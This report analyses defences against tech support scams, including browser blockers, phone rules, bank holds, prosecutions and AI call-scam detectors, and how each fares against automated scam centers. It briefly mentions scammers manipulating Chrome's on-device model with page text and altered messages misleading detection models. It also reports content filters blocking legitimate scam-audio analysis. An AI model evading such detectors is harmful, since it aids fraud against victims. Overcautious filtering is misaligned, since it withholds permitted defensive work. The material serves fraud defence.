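Microsoft took down about 66,000 malicious domains and web addresses in roughly the year after May 2024, or about 180 a day, partly thanks to the tips that led to the Japan case. It is hard to say how much this hurt scammers. *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* (Bawa, Lim and Lu, 2025) reports that the average malicious site exists for less than 10 minutes, so scammers had probably abandoned many of the 66,000 already. A network that makes its pop-ups automatically can also cheaply replace any that are taken down.

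The speed of blocking therefore matters more than the number of pages removed. Microsoft's Edge browser has a "scareware blocker", an image-recognition model that runs on the user's computer and looks for pages that take over the whole screen. According to Microsoft's *Protecting more Edge users with expanded Scareware blocker availability and real-time protection* (2025), each scam a user reported led to protection for about 50 other people. One fake police page accused people of crimes and demanded payment to unlock their computers. 30 percent of the people it targeted had seen it before anyone reported it. When the same scam returned on a new site, a faster system blocked it after it had reached 5 percent.

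If a page reaches a sixth as many people for the same money, each lead costs six times as much. That would raise the earlier estimate of roughly $1.33 a lead to $8, and a center where one caller in 100 pays would spend about $800 on leads to sell a $750 repair. The real effect must be much smaller, because Microsoft gives figures for only one scam and the blocklist protects only people who use Microsoft's filter. Scammers who pay for each view also save money when a page goes down early.

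When a page does something typical of a tech support scam, such as locking the keyboard, Google's Chrome browser passes the page's contents to a small language model on the user's computer, which infers the page's purpose. Google's blocklist service then decides whether to show a warning. Running the model on the user's computer lets Chrome check the page the user sees, whereas some sites show a harmless page to security companies' automated visitors. At its launch in May 2025, the check ran only for people who had turned on Chrome's strongest protection, though other users benefited when it led Google to add a site to the blocklist. Bawa and colleagues expected scammers to try to manipulate the model's output with text on the page or to wait until the check was over.

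*How we're using AI to combat the latest scams* (Bawa and Parakh, 2025) also reports that Google's search engine now catches 20 times as many scam pages as before, and that scams posing as airline customer service have fallen by more than 80 percent in search results. It doesn't explain how Google measured this. People can still reach the same scammers by other routes, such as the fake airline numbers that appeared in ChatGPT's answers nine months later.

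Bing banned ads for third-party tech support in 2016, and Google restricted them in 2018. These rules also shut out honest repair shops, because their ads are hard to tell from scammers' ads. IC3 still lists search ads among the usual ways scammers find victims, so the rules have at best made such ads harder to place.

### Rules for phone calls

In the US, phone companies add a digital signature to calls on internet-based networks. The company receiving the call uses the signature to check whether the caller has the right to use the number on the screen. This system, called STIR/SHAKEN, makes it harder to fake a number, but a scammer calling from a number they have the right to use will pass the check.

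Scammers can get real numbers in bulk from "SIM farms". PYMNTS's *AI Takes On the Spam Call Epidemic* describes these as clusters of SIM cards that can place thousands of calls at once, with each number making few enough calls to look normal. Researchers at Virginia Tech are training AI to spot groups of SIM cards that behave alike, using a simulated phone network because phone companies guard their real data. Americans received 29.6 billion robocalls in 2025, or nearly 90 per person, so filters still leave scammers many chances to reach people.

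None of this helps much with tech support scams, because most victims dial the number themselves, so the phone company has no suspicious incoming call to block. It can cut off the number they dial, though, and this may be a better target than the pop-up, since one number can appear on many pages.

In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US phone companies, ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under a 1991 law, so callers need a person's consent before calling with one. The rule doesn't cover a fake technician who only answers calls, and a scammer who makes cold calls is already breaking more serious laws.

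Since January 2025, the FTC's telemarketing rule has covered calls that people make to companies selling tech support, which makes it easier for the agency to seek fines and refunds. The rule applies whether a person or a machine answers the call. It should work best against businesses within reach of US courts, such as Capstone Technologies, and do little to deter the owner of a call center in Noida, India.

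### The executives who served scam centers

Prosecutors can also pursue the companies that connect the calls. In May 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Two Business Executives Plead Guilty in Tech-Support Fraud Scheme* that Adam Young and Harrison Gevirtz, the call-routing executives mentioned earlier, had pleaded guilty to misprision of a felony, which means knowing about a serious crime and concealing it. Their company supplied phone numbers and forwarded and tracked calls.

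Phone companies and law enforcement had sent the executives numerous complaints and inquiries about customers who ran tech support scams. The executives responded by advising some of these customers on how to attract fewer complaints and keep their accounts.

A case like this can affect many centers at once, because one routing company serves many centers. It could also raise the price of calls. If fear of prosecution led routing companies to charge ten times the earlier 13 cents a call, a center where one caller in 100 pays would spend $130 on routing for each sale, up from $13. An automated center would pay this too, because a voice agent also needs phone numbers and someone to route its calls.

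The investigation also led to the convictions of five fraudsters based in India and a former employee of the company. However, it began in 2020 and the pleas came in 2026, and a call center can change suppliers many times in six years.

### How a phone can recognize a scam call

On some phones, Google's Scam Detection feature can now warn people during a call, using AI that runs on the phone itself. Google hasn't published much about how accurate it is, so the best evidence comes from researchers.

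Shen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment*, tested a method for detecting fraud during phone calls. Speech recognition turns the call into text, and each time one person finishes speaking, a language model reads the conversation so far and labels it "fraud" or "safe". If the label is "fraud", the phone shows a warning. The researchers tested five models on Chinese transcripts, some from real calls posted online and others synthetic. The synthetic set included ordinary conversations written to contain suspicious words.

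The models flagged 98 to 100 percent of the scam calls (their recall). Precision, the share of flagged calls that really are scams, was at least 94 percent on the real calls, but for four of the five models it was only 70 to 77 percent on the synthetic ones. A model with 70 percent precision wrongly flagged about two in five of the ordinary calls. In one of these, an airline agent was helping a customer rebook a flight, and the model flagged the call when the agent mentioned a payment.

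Shen and colleagues then let the models answer "uncertain" and wait. For one model, precision on the synthetic calls rose from 70 to 85 percent. But across all the models, recall fell to between 90 and 98 percent, and warnings came later. In a call from a fake police officer, the first version flagged the scam at the sixth remark, while the more cautious version waited until the tenth, when the caller asked for the victim's ID card details.

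Where to set the alarm depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose that *p* is the chance that a call is a scam, *L* is what the victim would lose, *h* is the chance that a warning makes the victim hang up, and *A* is the cost of a false alarm. A warning is worth giving if

*p* × *h* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *A*.

Suppose a victim would lose $750, one warning in five works and a false alarm costs $1 in annoyance. The phone should then warn whenever the chance of a scam is above about 1 in 150. Blocking the call always stops the scam, but wrongly cutting someone off from their doctor or bank might cost $50, so the phone should block only when the chance is above about 1 in 16. These numbers are invented, but they show why a phone should warn people much more readily than it blocks calls. However, people who get too many false alarms will start ignoring them or turn the feature off, which lowers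 *h*, the share of warnings that work.

### Warnings from sound alone

A phone can also check a call for scams without transcribing it. Vo, Dinh and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Warning Comes Too Late*, trained a system that scores the audio directly, first after 10 seconds and then every two seconds. In a test on 320 synthetic English calls, it scored a randomly chosen scam call higher than a randomly chosen ordinary call about 95 percent of the time after 10 seconds, and 98 percent after 20.

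These scores probably make the task look easier than it is. A crude comparison system that used only the length of each call scored 86 percent on the same measure when the researchers combined three versions of it, so the synthetic scams must have differed from the ordinary calls in ways that have little to do with fraud. On a larger set of Mandarin calls, Vo and colleagues' system was right only 71 percent of the time. They ran it on servers, not phones, and they advise against using such scores to block calls automatically.

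Safeguards that AI companies build to stop misuse can also keep audio systems from detecting scams. *Exploring the Limits of Audio-Based Detection of Turkish Phone Call Scams* (2026) tested language models on 100 calls. The models did worse with recordings than with transcripts, mainly because their content filters blocked calls that contained swearing, threats or people posing as police. With uncorrected transcripts, one model found 98 percent of the scams without any false alarms.

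Scammers can adapt to these systems too. Scam calls currently open in such similar ways that software can recognize them, but a language model could word each call differently. *One Size Fits All?* (2025), a paper on hiding private details from the models that check calls, mentions earlier research in which altered scam messages misled such models. A fake technician still has to ask for remote access or money at some point, and that request is hard to disguise, but a warning that comes only then may be too late.

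### Whether people listen to a warning

*SCRIPTMIND* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how warnings affect people. The researchers, some of whom work for the Korean police, trained a language model on 571 real phone scams in which callers posed as prosecutors. This model was better than general models at telling these scams from genuine police calls. It wrongly flagged about 2 percent of the genuine calls, compared with about 20 percent for GPT-4o and two thirds for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Newer general models may do better.

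The researchers then had 98 people listen to a simulated scam call and rate their suspicion at five points. One group got no warning, a second got a single warning when the caller asked for financial information, and a third saw the model's prediction of what the caller would say next at each stage. The idea is that a scammer can explain away a warning more easily than a series of accurate predictions.

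| Stage of the call | No warning | One warning | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller introduces a fake case | 5.07 | 5.40 | 5.63 |
| Caller asks for financial information | 5.23 | 6.00 | 6.27 |
| Caller announces a summons | 4.43 | 5.63 | 5.73 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that a single warning worked no better than no warning, while the predictions kept people suspicious. The evidence for this is weak, because in the last two stages the group with one warning was much closer to the group with predictions than to the group with no warning. With only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a benefit from a single warning.

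Unlike real victims, the participants also knew from the start that the caller might be a scammer. They only rated their suspicion and never had to decide whether to hang up on a frightening caller who already controlled their screen.

### Bots that waste scammers' time

Defenders can pose as victims instead of warning them. *Game of Phones* (Basta, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with language models playing both a scammer who wanted card details and a "baiter" who pretended to be a victim and tried to keep the call going. Before each remark, a model chose a tactic, such as stalling or asking a question, based on what had worked in its last 20 calls. A call ended when the scammer got all the fake card details, hung up or reached 50 turns.

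| Model | Games won by the baiter | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 59% | 42 turns |
| GPT-4 | 51% | 35 turns |
| Mixtral | 12% | 29 turns |

The best model, DeepSeek, had averaged only 23 turns in an earlier version that didn't learn from past games. Basta and colleagues estimate that each call would cost 10 to 30 cents.

The games were simulated, and the same model played both sides of each one, so DeepSeek's 59 percent may mean that it is a good baiter or a poor scammer. Basta and colleagues also had to invent the scoring, because they had no data on how real scammers decide. The scammer got 15 points for hanging up early and 100 for getting all the card details, and lost at most 5 for the time a game took. Real scammers might give up sooner or later than these rules encourage.

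Wasting a scam center's time would cost it much less if a voice agent handled the call instead of a person. If a turn takes 25 seconds, 42 turns last about 17 minutes. On the earlier estimates, a call of that length costs a center in India about the same with a human caller as with a cheap voice agent. But a human caller can't take another call in the meantime, which could cost the center about $16 in lost takings. A voice agent can take other calls at the same time, so the center loses only the cost of the call.

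An automated center that buys its calls from a broker would still lose money to baiting, because it pays roughly $1.33 for each lead and 13 cents for routing before anyone speaks. If half the callers were bots, the center would pay twice as much for leads per victim. At first this money would go to the brokers, who are part of the scam, but centers would probably stop buying from a broker whose callers never pay. Bots that find out where victims are told to send money also help investigators, whether a person or a language model answers the call.

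### Holds, questions and refunds

A bank can delay a large payment or ask the customer about it at the counter. The delay gives the customer time to calm down or talk to a relative. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have good reason to suspect fraud.

Scammers adapt by telling victims what to say. A victim who thinks the bank's staff are part of the problem will lie to them, so the question at the counter achieves nothing. Victims can find it hard to recognize a scam. In 2025, Operation Level Up, an FBI program for a different fraud, contacted 3,780 people who were losing money to fake cryptocurrency investments, and 78 percent didn't know it was a scam. The FBI estimates that the program saved them about $226 million, or $60,000 each. A refund scam may be over in an afternoon, which leaves less time to find the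 victim. Gold courier scams can go on for days, which gives banks and police a better chance.

Refund rules affect how hard banks try to stop scams. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people who were tricked into sending money by domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half, which gives the receiving bank a reason to look for money mules among its own customers. The rules don't cover cash, gold, gift cards or transfers abroad, so scammers can ask for those instead.

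In the US, the main question in a dispute is who made the payment. The law generally protects customers from electronic transfers they didn't authorize, but not from those they made themselves because they were deceived. Refund scams are hard to classify because the scammer often controls the victim's computer. The victim has a fairly strong claim if the scammer sends the money, but the bank can refuse a refund if the victim types in the same transfer while the scammer watches. Wire transfers have weaker protection either way. According to the Senate's figures on Zelle, the biggest banks rarely refunded customers who had been tricked into paying.

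American banks therefore bear less of the loss than British ones and have less reason to slow down customers who want to move their own money. If banks had to cover more of the loss, though, they might hold more legitimate payments or close the accounts of customers they consider risky, and some customers might falsely claim to be victims.

### Freezing stolen money

When a victim reports a transfer quickly, the FBI's recovery team can ask the receiving bank to freeze it. If that bank has already sent it on, the team can also follow the money. In 2025 the team acted on 3,900 cases with $1.16 billion in attempted thefts and froze $679 million, or 58 percent.

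This is one of the best results for any countermeasure, but it is weak evidence about tech support scams. The average case involved about $300,000, and historically, in most cases, criminals have tricked a company into paying the wrong account. In 642 of the cases, the victims were 60 or older. The team froze $33 million of their money, about half of what they reported losing.

Only 360 of those cases involved tech support scams or stolen bank accounts. People aged 60 and over filed 21,333 tech support complaints that year, so the team acted on fewer than 2 percent of them. It froze $33 million for older victims across all types of fraud, which is about 3 percent of what they lost to tech support scams alone. Many victims probably report too late, or pay in forms that a bank can't freeze. More than half of all tech support losses in 2025 involved cryptocurrency.

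Platforms, phone companies and banks seem to have a lot of room for improvement. For example, when an older customer reports a suspicious wire transfer, the bank could automatically offer to contact the FBI instead of leaving the customer to find the right website.

### Arrests

The FBI and Indian police made about 175 arrests in 13 joint operations in 2025, and more than 475 in 27 operations since 2022. The pace has increased, but the numbers are small compared with the industry. People reported losing $2.9 billion to call center fraud in 2025. If every scam caller brought in as much as those at the Kolkata center, about $133,000 each if its takings came from a single year, that would take about 22,000 workers. On that very rough estimate, the 2025 joint operations caught fewer than 1 percent of them. Indian police also make many arrests without the FBI, and some of the money went to centers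 in other countries.

Arresting a caller may not matter much to an owner who can hire another for $300 a month. Arresting the people who handle the money should do more damage. In November 2025, more than 100 officers carried out arrests and searches aimed at an international network that had allegedly taken over $40 million from more than 500 Americans. The FBI announced 19 arrests.

*Telecom Executives Plead Guilty to Tech Support Fraud* (Truță, 2026) describes an operation in which American, Chinese and Dubai authorities made at least 276 arrests over cryptocurrency investment fraud and shut down at least nine compounds. That approach depends on the scammers having a compound. If automation leaves no office to raid, police will have to find the owners through suppliers, bank accounts or couriers, as they already do in the larger cases.

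### Which measures still work against a machine

| Measure | What it makes more expensive | Effect if a machine does the talking |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking pop-ups and fake search results | Leads | Unchanged |
| Cutting off numbers and prosecuting call routers | Every call | Unchanged |
| Authenticating callers, requiring consent for AI voices | Cold calls | At least as strong, but victims who call in get no help |
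| Warnings during a call | Persuasion | Possibly weaker, if the wording varies more |
| Bots that waste time | Callers' time and leads | Much weaker, except for the cost of leads |
| Holds and refund rules | Cash-out | Unchanged |
| Raids on offices | Staff and premises | Weaker |
| Arrests of couriers and money mules | Cash-out | Unchanged |

Payment measures also have a larger effect. In the earlier example of a $750 fake repair, a machine that worked for free would save a center with good leads $32 to $54 per sale in talk time and commission. The center keeps about $615 to $700 of each sale after cash-out, so banks would cancel those savings if they stopped another 5 to 9 percent of its payments. At a center with poor leads, where free labor would save more, they would have to stop about 14 to 29 percent.

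Card networks already do something like this by closing the accounts of merchants with too many disputed sales, as happened to Tech Live Connect. But scammers have since moved toward cryptocurrency and gold, so a measure that covers only one type of payment may push victims into another. Gold dealers and companies that sell cryptocurrency would have to slow large purchases as well. That would inconvenience many honest customers, but a first-time buyer in their eighties who wants $250,000 worth of gold is unusual enough to justify a phone call.

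### Signs that defenders are gaining

The prices scammers pay would be among the best evidence of whether these defenses work. If browsers and search engines are blocking more pop-ups, brokers should charge more than the earlier $1.33 or so for a call. If banks and police are making it harder to collect money, parcel crews and money mules should demand more than the 18 percent or so that Zhao Wang kept. Police find invoices and messages about fees when they arrest brokers and couriers, so prosecutors could publish these prices each year without revealing anything useful to scammers.

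Banks could report how many payments they held, how many of those turned out to be scams, and how often the customer insisted on paying anyway. The FBI could report its recovery team's results for tech support scams separately, including how many hours passed before each victim complained. A rise in the number of cases would be more encouraging than a rise in the team's 58 percent success rate, which the team could raise just by taking on easier cases.

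Phone makers could test their scam warnings in randomized trials. Google could turn on Scam Detection for a random half of the people who agreed to take part, then ask everyone a year later whether they had lost money to a caller. If one person in 1,000 normally lost money this way and the warnings prevented a fifth of those losses, the test would need about 350,000 people in each group. That would be hard for a university but feasible for Google, whose software runs on billions of phones. The test should also count how many people turned the feature off and how many legitimate calls it interrupted.

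Total losses reported to the FBI are an unreliable measure, because they could fall if victims stopped reporting or rise if banks started encouraging them to report. The yearly survey suggested earlier would avoid this problem. It should also record how people paid, because a fall in bank transfers alone might only mean that scammers had switched to cash, gold or cryptocurrency.
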